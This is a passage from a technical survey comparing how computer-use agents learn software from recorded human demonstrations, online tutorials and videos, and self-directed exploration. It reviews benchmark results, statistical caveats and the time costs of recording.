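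*OS-Genesis* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) compares people and exploration as sources of training data. Training on these recordings changes the agent's weights, whereas AppAgent only reads its notes. The usual way to produce such data is to start with a list of tasks and have a person or a model carry them out. *OS-Genesis* reverses this order in a procedure called reverse task synthesis.

A simple program first clicks, types and scrolls through apps in an Android emulator and websites in a browser. It follows fixed rules, except that GPT-4o writes suitable text for input fields. The program saves a screenshot before and after each action. GPT-4o then uses each pair to write an instruction that describes the step, such as clicking a dropdown to display its options. Next, it comes up with a larger goal that the step could serve, such as configuring the application's settings, so the tasks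 are based on functions the program has found.

GPT-4o then attempts each invented task from the beginning, and the record of the attempt becomes a training example. Many attempts go wrong, but they stay in the training data because the agent can still learn something about the interface from a half-finished one. GPT-4o scores each attempt from 1 to 5 for completeness and coherence, and training draws examples in proportion to their scores.

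Sun and colleagues used about 1,000 of these recordings to train each of three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. On AndroidWorld, where an agent completes tasks in a running emulator, the success rate of one of them, Qwen2-VL-7B, rose from 0.9% to 17.4%. The same model reached only 9.8% when trained on about 1,500 recordings of tasks that GPT-4o had generated from the apps' opening screens. Exploring first therefore led to better practice tasks. The improvement on the web benchmark WebArena was smaller, from 7.5% to 10.8%.

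For comparison, the team trained agents on 1,000 crowdworker recordings from the AndroidControl dataset. Agents trained on the synthetic recordings achieved more than 80% of the average success rate of agents trained on the human ones. This is a ratio, so both success rates could be low. For example, if agents trained on human recordings completed 20% of their tasks, 80% of that rate would be 16%.

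The comparison has other limitations. The human recordings came from the training portion of AndroidControl, which is also one of the test benchmarks, and this may have favored them there. Synthetic data generation covered only 20 of that benchmark's 833 apps. The synthetic recordings may have had an advantage too, because they were produced by GPT-4o, a much stronger model than the ones being trained. The agents therefore learned partly from a capable demonstrator, though not a human one. The experiment also measures general skill across many apps, so a company that wants its agent to learn one expense application can't infer from it that exploration will be 80% as good as a recording.

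A smaller experiment in the same paper had GPT-4o carry out 500 tasks written by people, then trained agents on the results. These agents did worse than agents trained on an equal amount of OS-Genesis data. Some of the human tasks didn't fit the current state of the app, and GPT-4o sometimes misunderstood what the writer wanted. Human recordings therefore seem to be valuable more for how people carry out tasks than for which tasks they think of. The human tasks were varied, but people carried them out with a narrow range of familiar actions. The synthetic recordings contained a wider range of actions.

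Sun and colleagues worked entirely in virtual environments, so they did not consider disruption to a normal system a concern. Their results do not include a count of the unwanted changes the clicking program made.

### What a fair comparison would need

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to run both methods on the same current agent, though several recent papers have most of the parts needed for such a comparison. *Work2Skill* tests models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and varies only the guidance in the prompt, but all of that guidance comes from human demonstrations. *VISUALSKILL* combines manuals with exploration, but it tests neither exploration alone nor demonstrations.

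*UI-Mate* (2026), from another team at Tencent, has perhaps the best design to build on. The agent attempts each task with and without a demonstration, while the instruction, starting state, step limit and automatic checker stay the same. A third condition, in which the agent gets notes from its own exploration, would add the missing comparison. The demonstrations would also have to change, because most are recordings of a stronger agent that people later completed and tidied up. The team also collected 45 human recordings of related tasks, but its main results exclude them.

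The most basic requirement for a direct comparison is to use the same agent throughout. *ShowUI-Aloha* (2026) compares its human-taught agent, which scored 60.1, with autonomous agents, the best of which scored 56.4. These are different systems with different models, and some of the autonomous agents get partial credit while the human-taught agent doesn't. We therefore can't tell from the ranking how much of the difference comes from the human teaching.

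The tasks and their starting conditions also have to match. If one agent watches a person do the same task it is later tested on, a fair comparison lets the exploring agent practise that task. Testing both on related but different tasks would show more about what each has learned. *Learning Reliable GUI Agents under Imperfect Priors* (2026), which compares several explorers with one another, starts each from a freshly installed app, logged out where possible, and gives the model-based ones the same underlying model. In contrast, some test runs in *Not All Graphs Are Maps* (2026) began with whatever the previous task had left on the screen, such as the last open tab in the Clock app.

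Budgets are harder to equate because the two methods use different resources. AppAgent's 40-step limit applies to the agent, while a demonstration takes a person's time. The recordings in *Work2Skill* average 80 seconds for one set of tasks and 119 seconds for the other, and all 350 total about eight and a half hours, not including the time for checking and repeating failed recordings. Exploration also takes human time if someone has to prepare a test account, write practice tasks or clean up afterwards. A fair study would record all of this and count the side effects of both methods. It could also ask people to spend the same number of minutes writing instructions, since AppAgent got its best result with the hand-written document.

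Finally, the study needs enough tasks and repeated runs. In *Not All Graphs Are Maps*, one agent also gained five tasks, completing 28 of 84 without notes from exploration and 33 with them. The paper's exact paired p-value of 0.23 implies that the agent completed eight tasks only with the notes and three only without them. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as AppAgent's, a study would need roughly 210 tasks per method if each method had its own tasks, or about 125 if both attempted the same tasks and their results differed on a fifth of them. Even then, one attempt at each task may mislead. On a task in the game-development program Godot, *UI-Mate*'s agent scored from 37% to 84% in five runs under identical conditions, without any demonstration.

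## Experiments with recorded human walkthroughs

Most experiments on demonstrations compare an agent that has learned from a recording with the same agent without one. This can measure how much the recording adds, but not whether the agent could have learned the same things by exploring. *Work2Skill* (October 2026), the largest of these experiments, uses 350 recordings and models much closer to those in today's agents than AppAgent's GPT-4.

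### From recording to skill file

The recorder, a Mac application, saves still images as well as the video and the input log. It takes them when something is likely to change, such as at a click or a window switch. On a remote Linux desktop, a second program looks up the name and role of the control under each click. By default the recorder summarises typing instead of logging every key, although the video can still show private information.

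The model that writes the skill file reads the task's instruction and looks at images from the start, end and critical steps of the recording. It then selects what else to inspect, and it can return to the recording after writing a draft. For one restaurant booking, GPT-5.5 made 30 tool calls, looked at 22 images and sampled the 156-second video twice.

The model also gets a written policy for skill files. Under this policy, a change that the person made in the recording, for example by clicking Submit, shows how the application works but doesn't authorise the agent to make that change in other tasks. A skill file for the expense application should therefore explain how to submit a claim, but whether the agent submits one should depend on the user's request. If the recording leaves something unclear, the model must note this in the file or name something on the screen that the agent can check.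 Before the model finishes, a program checks the file's format and whether the model has reread it. Nobody tests the skill at this stage, so a false statement about a button can go undetected.

Of the 350 recordings, 64 show tasks from MyPCBench, a benchmark of office work and personal errands such as booking flights and preparing tax returns. The other 286 show tasks from OSWorld-Verified, which covers widely used programs such as Chrome, LibreOffice and GIMP. Each task has one recording. The team left out OSWorld tasks that a person couldn't complete and discarded recordings that skipped key steps or ended in the wrong state. Ordinary office recordings would contain more mistakes and detours, so the results probably slightly overstate how much demonstrations help.

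### Results on the demonstrated tasks

Each model wrote its own skill files and then attempted the tasks in the recordings, with the relevant file added to its instructions. The no-documentation baseline had the same tools and 100-step limit.

| Model | MyPCBench, no skill file | MyPCBench, with skill file | OSWorld-Verified, no skill file | OSWorld-Verified, with skill file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
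| GPT-5.5 | 23.4% | 48.4% | 71.0% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.2% | 50.0% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 9.4% | 20.3% | 32.2% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 6.3% | 12.5% | 26.9% | 32.5% |

All four models improved on both benchmarks, by 6.3 to 25 points on MyPCBench and by 1.4 to 7.7 points on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 completed 15 of the 64 MyPCBench tasks without a skill file and 31 with one. An exact paired test gives a p-value of at most about 0.03, regardless of how much the two sets of completed tasks overlap. Opus 4.8 gained only five tasks, too few to reach the conventional 0.05 threshold whatever the overlap. The gains on OSWorld-Verified may be smaller because the stronger models can already use these programs well. Opus completed 223 of the 286 tasks without a skill file and 227 with one.

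The 25-point gain for GPT-5.5 probably exaggerates what it learned. Without a skill file, it already averaged 74.7 out of 100 on the benchmark's partial-credit score, usually doing most of a task but missing something. Skill files written by the far weaker Qwen3.5-9B also helped it finish more tasks. With them, GPT-5.5 fully completed 39.1% of the tasks, while its average partial credit rose by only about one point. It may have needed little more than a reminder to do everything the user asked and check the result, which a generic checklist could provide without any recording. The experiment didn't test such a checklist, so it can't separate the effect of a reminder from the effect of what GPT-5.5 learned from the recordings.

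### The demonstrated task and the changed task

An agent can pass a test on the demonstrated task without having learned anything about the application. Suppose the recording shows an employee claiming an $18 taxi fare, and the test is to claim the same fare. The agent can repeat the employee's choices without knowing what the other categories are for or why a client's name goes in the comment field. If the test is instead a $40 fare for a different client, the agent has to know which parts of the recording to keep and which to change.

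Some systems aim to repeat a demonstration exactly. *Instruction Agent* (Li, Hultquist and colleagues, 2025) turns a single recording into a list of steps, which its agent follows strictly. The agent checks the screen after each click and tries to back up if something has gone wrong. One 21-step list, for bookmarking several researchers' web pages, names every link to click and the folder to create, so the agent doesn't have to work out any steps itself.

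Li and colleagues at Microsoft tested this agent on 20 tasks drawn at random from the 130 in OSWorld that three leading agents had all failed. It completed 12 of them, or 60%. The comparison exaggerates the agent's advantage, because the tasks were chosen from those the other agents had failed, and the team didn't run its own agent without the recordings. Without the parts that check each step and backtrack after errors, the agent completed eight. Even with a complete and correct procedure, it often failed because it clicked in the wrong place.

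*Work2Skill* includes a better test of learning. For each of the 64 MyPCBench tasks, the researchers wrote a variant in the same application, and the agents attempted it with the skill file from the original recording. One variant changed the destination, day and seat preference for a flight booking. Another asked for the two smallest investment positions instead of the three largest. GPT-5.6 helped write the variants and their scoring criteria, and people checked them.

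The skill files still helped. GPT-5.5 rose from 37.5% to 46.9%, Opus 4.8 from 45.3% to 54.7% and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B from 12.5% to 21.9%, a gain of six tasks each. Qwen3.5-9B rose from 6.3% to 12.5%, a gain of four. Each model's gain is weak evidence on its own, since a gain of six tasks has a p-value of 0.03 if no task got worse and 0.07 if one did. The evidence is more convincing because all four models improved, although they all used the same tasks and recordings. A gain of 6 to 9 points is probably the best available estimate of how much a recording helps a recent agent with closely related tasks.

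GPT-5.5's gain shrank from 25 points to 9.4, mainly because its success rate without skill files was 14 points higher on the variants. Its rate with them hardly changed (48.4% on the originals and 46.9% on the variants). The variants' wording may have helped the agent when it had no skill files. In one original task, the user casually asks the agent to move a card on a planning board. The variant adds an instruction to verify that the card has stayed in its new column, so the agent has less need of a skill file containing the same instruction.

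Many variants also stay close to the recording, since a flight to another city uses the same screens. Others differ more. For example, one recording takes an unfinished tax return as far as the review page, while its variant requires finding the refunds and confirmation number of a return the user has already filed. The published results don't separate near variants from distant ones, so they provide little evidence about functions that the person never opened.

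In *ShowUI-Aloha*, people also demonstrated an altered version of each test task. For example, someone showed the agent how to copy one picture to another folder to prepare it for copying a set of notebooks while keeping their folder structure. On a sample of 30 tasks, the GPT-4o agent completed 19 with the recordings and 11 without them. The p-value for this difference is between 0.008 and 0.20, depending on how many tasks the agent completed both with and without the recordings. Many of its failures on the full set of 361 tasks came from picking the wrong icon in a crowded toolbar or selecting text imprecisely, and knowing the procedure doesn't help much with either.

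In *LearnAct*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) varied how many recordings a phone agent gets and how similar they are to the test task. For each of 251 tasks in nine apps, they gave the agent one to three recordings of similar tasks in the same app. They then checked, screen by screen, whether the agent chose the same action as a person had, without having it carry out the tasks. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched the person on 19.3% of steps without recordings, 51.7% with one and 57.7% with three.

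This measure favours demonstrations, because an agent that takes a different but equally good route gets no credit. Much of the improvement also didn't depend on the recordings being relevant. Randomly chosen ones raised Gemini's accuracy to 41.6%, giving about two thirds of the gain from a single well-chosen recording. Since the tasks average almost 14 steps, an agent that gets 58% of its steps right will rarely finish one. The team left Gemini out of the live test because it had completed so few tasks in preliminary trials.

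In the live test, two smaller models attempted 101 tasks with one recording each. Qwen2-VL-7B's success rate rose from 9.9% to 21.1%, and UI-TARS-7B-SFT's rose from 18.1% to 32.8%. Liu and colleagues had also trained both models on other recordings, so the recording in the prompt may not account for the whole gain.

For an agent that already handles phones fairly well, a recording seems to help much more with similar tasks than with other tasks in the same app. With three recordings, the share of steps on which UI-TARS matched the person rose by 13.9 percentage points when both the screens and the actions resembled those of the test task. When neither did, it rose by only 2.7 points.

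### What the agent takes from a recording

*Work2Skill* also reports results with parts of the recordings removed before GPT-5.5 wrote its skill files. With the full recordings, GPT-5.5 completed 31 of the 64 original MyPCBench tasks. It completed between 17 and 22 when the recordings lacked either the still images, the names of the controls, or both the input log and the click markers drawn on the images.

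These losses are large, given how much the sources duplicate one another. Without the still images, the model had the video and a list of every action, but average partial credit fell to 74.6, almost exactly what GPT-5.5 had achieved with no skill file. Results on 64 tasks are noisy, so the exact order of importance may not hold up. A list of actions with the names of the controls did produce better skill files than video alone, so a company that can keep only one of the two should probably keep the list.

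In one MyPCBench task, the user wants a table for ten at a restaurant called Cotogna. Before confirming the booking with a note about the party, the agent should look up three other restaurants in case Cotogna is full and save the top two as favourites. GPT-5.5 tried the task with guidance that each of three methods had produced from the same recording. With guidance from either of the two older methods, it made the booking but didn't finish dealing with the alternatives or check that its changes had survived a refresh, and it scored 55 out of 100. With the new skill file, it scored 100.

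Much of that file restates the user's request as an ordered checklist, but it also includes warnings about the application. The search page may go back to its default date and party size, and the agent shouldn't click the heart next to a restaurant that is already a favourite, because this would remove it from the favourites. These warnings are useful, but an agent could discover both facts by exploring, since neither depends on anything that only the user knows. The comparison also has no run without guidance, so it doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 would have done from the request alone.

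### When a recording makes the agent worse

The same recording can help or hurt depending on how a system converts it. *Work2Skill* also tested plain lists of actions in the style of ShowUI-Aloha. On the original MyPCBench tasks, these lists lowered Opus 4.8's success rate from 42.2% to 34.4%. Chance could explain that loss of five tasks, but the lists also lowered the success rates of all four models on OSWorld-Verified, by about 1 to 3 points. On MyPCBench, however, the same kind of list raised GPT-5.5's success rate from 23.4% to 37.5%.

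The comparison kept only the actions from each step, so it isn't a fair test of ShowUI-Aloha. In the full system, each step also describes the screen, the likely reason for the action and the expected result, and a separate planner uses all of it. With only the actions, an agent has a record of what the person clicked but can't easily identify which clicks mattered.

*Demo2Tutorial* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) converts recordings into illustrated tutorials for people and agents. It infers the intention behind each action, then groups the steps under larger goals. In the comparison, the models received only the tutorials' text, without the pictures. The tutorials raised GPT-5.5's score from 23.4% to 37.5% on the original MyPCBench tasks, but on the variants it scored slightly lower with a tutorial (35.9%) than without one (37.5%). Opus 4.8 gained nothing on either set, while Qwen3.5-9B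 gained as much on the variants from the tutorials as from the skill files. How much the tutorials help with changed tasks therefore seems to depend on the model, and the missing pictures may also matter.

Xing, Lin and Lieberman (2026), in *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?*, compared two layouts of the same recorded actions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 on Google Slides tasks with no recording, with a flat numbered list of actions, or with the same actions grouped under headings such as "Open text box tool". The model sent commands directly to Google Slides, so it couldn't fail by misplacing a click.

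The recordings helped when the request was vague. On 43 vague tasks, such as making a slide look more professional, the success rate was 76.7% without a recording, 86.0% with a flat list of steps and 90.7% with grouped steps. On 42 precisely worded tasks, the success rate was between 85.7% and 88.1% in every condition. A recording adds little if the user has already said exactly what to do and the model knows the program.

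Xing and colleagues recommend grouped steps over flat lists, but their evidence is weak. On the 43 vague tasks, the two formats differ by only two successes. Across all 85 tasks, the simplest grouped format succeeded on three where the flat list failed and failed on one where the flat list succeeded (p = 0.63).

When the task was to make a title and subtitle consistent, the model succeeded in all three attempts without a recording. It failed in all three with the flat list because it mixed up the steps for the two pieces of text. When the steps were grouped, it succeeded in two of three. On two of the precise tasks, the model succeeded without a recording and failed with one in every format. Those recordings contained positions or colours that were wrong for the task, and headings couldn't correct them. In the expense application, an agent would make the equivalent mistake if it copied the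 recorded client's name into every new claim.

*OmegaUse-SOP* (2026) tests agents in PVsyst, a program engineers use to simulate solar power systems, on tasks based on real client work. The models probably know this program less well. Recorded expert procedures improved task completion for both open and commercial models. Here too, interpreting the recorded actions was important for turning the logs into usable instructions.

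### The missing comparison with exploration

A gain over the no-documentation baseline shows that the recording supplied something useful that the agent lacked, but not that a person had to supply it. In the restaurant task, for example, a few minutes of practice might have revealed that the search page resets.

*Work2Skill* would be fairly easy to extend with an exploration condition. GPT-5.5 used an average of about 335,000 tokens (the units of text and images that a model processes) to write the guidance for each MyPCBench task. In the new condition, it could use a similar number to explore the application and write a skill file from its own attempts, and the agent would then try the same variants. If exploration also added about nine points, the recordings would have been unnecessary for tasks of this kind.

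The choice of tasks would also matter. In the published examples, the user's request already contains most of the rules, such as how many restaurants to look up or how to break a tie between investments. Exploration might do well on tasks like these, but it would do much worse if success depended on an unwritten rule like the one on taxi fares. A benchmark whose requests state every rule can easily understate the main advantage of demonstrations.

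### What the recordings cost people

The 64 MyPCBench recordings took about 2.1 hours, and the other 286 took about 6.4 hours. On the original MyPCBench tasks, GPT-5.5 completed 16 more with skill files, so each extra success took about 8 minutes of recording. Opus 4.8 completed five more, at 25 minutes each. On OSWorld-Verified, each extra success took 17 minutes of recording for GPT-5.5 and 95 minutes for Opus. A person could have done any of these tasks by hand in a minute or two, so a recording is not worth making if the agent uses it only once.

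Reuse changes this. Suppose a task takes a person *t* minutes, a recording costs the same *t* minutes, and the skill file raises the agent's success rate by *g*. Whenever the agent fails, a person does the task by hand. Each use of the skill file then saves *g* × *t* minutes on average, and the number of uses needed to recover the recording time is

n = t / (g × t) = 1 / g

The number of uses needed to recover the time spent recording doesn't depend on the length of the task. It is about 11 with the 9.4-point gain on the changed tasks, 16 with a 6.3-point gain, and about 70 with the 1.4-point gain that Opus made on OSWorld-Verified.

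A recording takes longer to produce than it does to play. The OSWorld recordings average 35 actions in 80 seconds, or one every 2.3 seconds, which suggests that the demonstrators had already worked out what to do. If this preparation, the failed recordings and the checking together tripled the time needed, the break-even point at a 9.4-point gain would rise from 11 uses to 32.

For some tasks, the calculation underestimates the value of recording. An employee with a real taxi fare to claim will spend the two minutes anyway, so recording adds only the time needed to start the recorder and check the resulting file. A failure can also have worse consequences than having to redo the task, for instance if the agent sends a wrong claim to the manager. A skill file that prevents even one such mistake may justify the recording. Recording is hardest to justify for an application with many rarely used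 functions, because each group of related tasks needs its own recording and few of them will reach 11 uses.

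## Experiments with published tutorials and videos

Published tutorials avoid most of the work of recording a walkthrough, because somebody has already made them for human learners. Popular software has plenty of them, but they aren't made for a particular agent or company. A video about the expense application might show last year's layout, with Submit at the top of the page, and a demonstration account whose categories differ from the company's. It would lack the log of clicks and control names that *Work2Skill*'s recorder keeps. The presenter may also skip a step, such as clicking into a field before typing, because human viewers do that without being told.

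### How much software tutorials cover

Even for popular programs, many tasks have no single tutorial that covers them. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, searched Google for tutorials on 360 tasks from OSWorld. For each task, one of three annotators picked the most helpful tutorial and tried to complete the task by following it. This worked for 110 tasks, or 31%. For the rest, either no tutorial existed or the task needed several combined. The researchers found no suitable tutorial for any of the 169 tasks in ScienceBoard, which covers specialised scientific programs.

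Videos seem to cover more tasks. *Learning from Online Videos at Inference Time for Computer-Use Agents* reports at least one relevant video for 211 of 361 OSWorld tasks, or 58%. But the standard was lower, because a model judged whether a video would help from its transcript and ten frames, and nobody tested the video by doing the task.

Developers deal with version differences mostly by filtering. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) excludes videos more than five years old because interfaces change. The video-search system rejects videos that don't show an Ubuntu desktop, the operating system used in its tests, and keeps several videos per task to cover different versions. Neither filter would exclude a video made outdated by a recent change, such as a button that moved last month. No study seems to have directly measured how much outdated tutorials harm an agent.

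### Learning from a video during the task

A tutorial video lasts several minutes, but at any moment the agent needs only the few seconds that match its current screen. The video-search system from November 2025 tries to find those seconds while the agent works, without retraining.

A language model writes a search query of fewer than ten words for the task, leaving out details like file names. The system takes the top 50 YouTube results and keeps English videos shorter than ten minutes. It then selects up to ten by title and description and checks the content of each. Tasks with at least one relevant video have an average of 3.6.

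Next, a vision model examines the frames where the screen changes and labels each of the presenter's actions with its type, target, start and end. Another model removes actions that don't matter, such as aimless cursor movements. The system then identifies what task, if any, each run of two or more consecutive actions completes. A video with 20 actions has 190 such runs (20 × 19 / 2). The system discards runs that don't complete a sensible task and saves the others as short demonstrations, each with a goal, a list of actions and screenshots.

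Before each step of the real task, the agent reads the goals of these demonstrations and shortlists up to three per video. It compares their opening screens and actions with its own situation, then loads one demonstration or none. It keeps the same demonstration for as long as it fits, to avoid changing plans at every step.

On the 211 tasks that had videos, the agent, which runs on GPT-5 mini, completed 46.8% without them and 50.3% with them. Transcripts alone made almost no difference (46.7%), and text tutorials from a web search lowered the success rate to 44.0%. The gain from videos was about seven tasks, which would be statistically significant only if the agent failed at most one task with videos that it had completed without them. Over all 361 tasks, including those without a video, the gain was 2.1 points.

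The gain also disappeared whenever the team simplified the system. The success rate was 46.9% with one video per task, 45.8% with a whole video as one long demonstration, 46.6% with the irrelevant actions left in, and 45.6% without screenshots. Either every part of the system is necessary, or the full system's 50.3% was partly luck.

On WebArena, a benchmark of simulated websites, videos raised the success rate from 47.3% to 51.5%. Most of the gain came from the copy of GitLab, a platform for software developers, where the rate rose from 33.9% to 44.1%. But these websites exist only in the benchmark, so YouTube has no tutorials for them. The team instead used videos that other researchers had recorded to teach the skills WebArena requires. These videos are closer to purpose-made walkthroughs than to tutorials an agent might find online.

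Sun, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Video-as-Experience*, provide some evidence that converting videos matters. When they put raw tutorial videos into the context of a small 9-billion-parameter model, its success rate on OSWorld fell from 43.5% to 38.7%. They then trained the model to turn videos into written guidance. Their full system reached 50.0% with guidance from videos with sound and 46.4% with guidance from silent videos. Speech therefore seems to help when a model can connect it to the picture, even though transcripts alone had no effect in the earlier experiment.

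In the full system, the agent first tries the task without a video, then watches a recording of its attempt and scores it. If the score is low, it resets the machine and tries again with guidance from a video, up to three attempts in total. When the small model made three attempts without videos and chose the best one, it reached 45.6%, so the video guidance added about 4 points.

The stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash gained little from the videos. On OSWorld, retrying and checking its own work raised its success rate from 61.7% to 67.7% without a tutorial, and it scored 67.4% with the videos. On 220 tasks from another benchmark, CUA-Gym, videos added 2.6 points, or about six tasks. Retrying may be a good substitute for tutorials, but only where the agent can reset.

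### Correct instructions that the agent can't carry out

Text tutorials lowered the success rate even though most such text is accurate. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UI-Evol*, examined instructions that the same search tool, Perplexica, had retrieved for a different agent. They judged the instructions correct for 45 of 50 sampled OSWorld tasks, meaning that an annotator could complete the task from them without any prior knowledge. But the best agent's success rate was only 41%.

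The paper doesn't explain exactly how it arrived at the 41%, which is about twice the agent's average with GPT-4o on the full benchmark. It is therefore more certain that a gap exists than how large it is. Zhang and colleagues attribute the gap to instructions that skip steps people find obvious, assume a different starting point, or require movements that agents perform badly.

In one task, the agent had to capitalise the first letter of every word in a LibreOffice document. The instructions were to select the text by dragging the mouse across it. On its first try the agent selected only part of the text, and on its second it dragged the selected passage to the end of the document. A person could have followed the same instructions without trouble, but pressing Ctrl+A would have been easier and safer for the agent.

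### Instructions written for the screen

Nguyen and colleagues tested instructions that fit the task more closely. Where no online tutorial covered a task, they had Gemini 3.8 Flash write one. They gave the model the request, the opening screenshot and web search, so its tutorials could refer to the actual files, columns and menus. Nobody checked these tutorials before the agents used them. The table gives average success rates over three runs, with a limit of 50 steps per task on OSWorld and the benchmark's own limits on ScienceBoard.

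| Model | OSWorld, no tutorial | OSWorld, with tutorial | ScienceBoard, no tutorial | ScienceBoard, with tutorial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 34.5% | 45.6% | not tested | not tested |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 44.9% | 51.7% | 14.8% | 36.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 68.2% | 29.0% | 44.2% |

On everyday software, the gain from tutorials shrank from 11 points for the weakest model to 2.5 for the strongest. On scientific software, the strongest model still gained 15 points, probably because its training data included much less about those programs. Among these programs, tutorials raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 46% to 80% in KAlgebra, a mathematical calculator, but by only 2 points in the mapping program GRASS GIS and not at all in the text editor TeXstudio.

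These figures may overstate what published tutorials contribute. Gemini wrote all of the ScienceBoard tutorials and 69% of the OSWorld ones, and it could add its own knowledge to what it found online. The gains on scientific software therefore measure how much instructions from a frontier model with web access help a smaller model. This may benefit companies, since they can ask such a model for instructions instead of searching for a tutorial.

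For the 110 tasks with a tested online tutorial, Nguyen and colleagues also had Gemini write its own version. Qwen3-VL-32B completed 63.8% of these tasks without a tutorial, 68.7% with the human tutorial and 74.7% with Gemini's. In a fuller system, where the model proposes three actions and then picks one, completion rates with the two kinds of tutorial were nearly equal (74.5% and 75.0%). A person who compared 20 pairs preferred Gemini's version in 17. Gemini's tutorials name the objects and values in the task, while the online ones explain a feature in general and leave the agent to apply it.

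The human tutorials raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on these tasks from 75.3% to 76.2%. When the agent had 15 steps per task instead of 50, the tutorials raised its score by 4.3 points. These differences are small and noisy, but they would make sense if the agent could work out most of the tutorials' content by itself when it had enough steps.

### Training on videos in bulk

*VideoAgentTrek* trains the model on videos instead of giving it text to read during a task. Lu and colleagues searched YouTube for terms such as "Excel tutorial" and sampled videos from the channels they found. If at least 80% of a sample was suitable, they added the whole channel. This produced about 55,000 videos totaling 10,000 hours. They then used a small model that detects mouse cursors to pick out 7,377 hours of people operating software.

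The videos don't come with a log of clicks, so the team trained models to reconstruct one. The first detects actions and marks when each one starts and ends. It learned from 154 hours of recordings with real mouse and keyboard logs. On test recordings, it found 70% of the actions, and 88% of its detections were correct. It found only 8% of key presses, which often leave little trace on the screen. A second model fills in the details, such as the position of a click or the text typed. Reviewers checked 500 of its predictions on YouTube videos and judged 66% correct. Finally, GPT-5 writes a short reason for each action.

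If the two kinds of error are independent, only about 46% of the real actions are recorded correctly in the training data (0.70 × 0.66). The chance that ten extracted actions in a row are all correct is below 2% (0.66¹⁰). Such a sequence would be too unreliable for an agent to follow as a walkthrough, but the data can still be useful for training because there is so much of it. The team obtained 1.52 million steps from 39,000 videos.

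The researchers trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B first on these steps and then on human recordings with accurate logs. Its success rate on OSWorld-Verified was 15.8%, compared with 9.3% after training on the human recordings alone. On AgentNetBench, which checks individual actions against acceptable answers, accuracy rose from 64.1% to 69.3%. With half the video data, the scores were 13.3% and 68.1%, so the second half added less than the first. The first training stage also included a small number of examples that teach a model to locate controls, which may account for part of the gain. Recent agents score far higher on OSWorld-Verified, and the experiment doesn't show whether more videos would improve them.

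This kind of training improves an agent's general ability to use software but doesn't teach one new application on demand. The first stage alone took about 60 hours on 32 high-end processors. If a vendor released a new expense application and ten tutorials appeared online, they would add 390 steps to the 1.52 million, at 39 steps per video, or about one in 4,000. A company that needs its agent to file claims next week would do better to give it the text of those tutorials.

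### Checking a tutorial by replaying it

Following a tutorial in the live software shows whether it still works. *AgentTrek* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) did this on a large scale to produce training data. The researchers searched an enormous collection of web text for tutorials, and a language model rewrote each one in a standard format with prerequisites, steps and the expected outcome. GPT-4o then carried out the steps on real websites. A separate GPT-4o evaluator judged whether each run had succeeded, and it agreed with human judgements 84% of the time.

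The 23,430 tutorials produced 10,398 successful runs on 127 websites, so more than half of the tutorials didn't lead to a successful run. Some of these may have been outdated, but the agent can also fail when the tutorial is correct. In a separate test on 400 tasks, agents succeeded on 52% with the tutorial's steps and on 16% with only the goal. Part of this difference has little to do with learning an application, because the tutorials also gave the address of the right page.

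Replaying tutorials brings back some of the risk of exploration. To check the last step of a tutorial about cancelling an order, an agent has to cancel an order. The risk is smaller than with exhaustive exploration because the agent only needs to press the buttons in the tutorial, and someone can read the steps beforehand and remove the dangerous ones.

That protection lasts only while the replay goes as planned. If a menu has moved, the agent has to explore to find it. This probably happens often, since more than half of the tutorials failed to produce a successful run. Xu and colleagues list data quality, noisy web text and changing interfaces as challenges for their method, but not side effects on the live websites.

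To fix instructions that agents can't follow, *UI-Evol* also starts with a run in the software. A model compares the screenshots before and after each action to establish what happened. It then compares the web instructions with these events and rewrites the instructions. In the LibreOffice task, it replaced dragging with Ctrl+A.

The revised instructions raised the average success rate from 19.5% to 22.0% with GPT-4o and from 25.6% to 28.4% with OpenAI's o3. The agent had already attempted the same tasks in the first run, so the gain on new tasks might be smaller. A failed first run has no lasting effect in the benchmark because each task starts from a fresh state, but on a user's computer, the run that revealed the problem with dragging would have rearranged their document.

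### What tutorials can replace

Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether small-scale exploration still helps an agent that has a tutorial. In one version of their system, the agent tries three candidate actions on copies of the virtual machine before each real action and looks up to three steps ahead. Without tutorials, looking two steps ahead raised Qwen3-VL-32B's success rate on OSWorld from 47.4% to 50.6%. With tutorials, looking ahead raised the rate from 57.4% to 57.7%.

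The tutorials had apparently already given the agent most of what it could learn from these trials. The agent also made poor use of the trials, often judging an unfinished task to be finished even when it could see the resulting screen. A model that reads screens better might learn more from the same trials.

Trying things out was more useful when a tutorial was incomplete. A tutorial for Celestia, a space simulator, gave three ways to travel to Neptune: pressing G, right-clicking or double-clicking. Pressing G works only after clicking on the 3D view, which the tutorial didn't mention. The agent without copies pressed G to no effect and used up its five steps before it could try the alternatives. The agent with copies tried all three and found that right-clicking worked. Across the 33 Celestia tasks, looking ahead raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 41% to between 45% and 55%, depending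 on how far ahead it looked.

For a well-documented public application, a good tutorial can replace much of the exploration of the features it describes, and the agent can limit its own trials to the steps that don't work. For newly released software, a model that writes instructions from a web search may find little beyond the vendor's manual. If a company has built its own expense application, there are no public tutorials, so the agent has to learn from internal documents, from an employee's recording or by exploring.

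## Experiments with self-directed exploration

Several experiments measure how much an agent's success rate rises after it clicks through an application on its own. The main ones don't also teach the same agent from recorded demonstrations, so they can't show whether a recording would have worked as well. Most experiments with recordings also test only one method.

The most systematic explorer is *OSExpert* (March 2026), the depth-first search system by Liu and colleagues.

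### A search through the menus

OSExpert has a planning module that proposes what to try, an action module that clicks and types, and a feedback module that judges the result. Before the search, the planning module guesses from the opening screen what type of file the program handles. If necessary, the agent creates a simple file of that type, because most commands in a word processor, for example, do nothing without text. The agent then opens a few menus to see how the program is organised, and lists the main controls.

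Each of these controls goes onto a stack, a list from which the agent always takes the newest entry. An entry contains the actions that lead to a particular screen and a plan for what to try there. The agent repeats these steps until the stack is empty:

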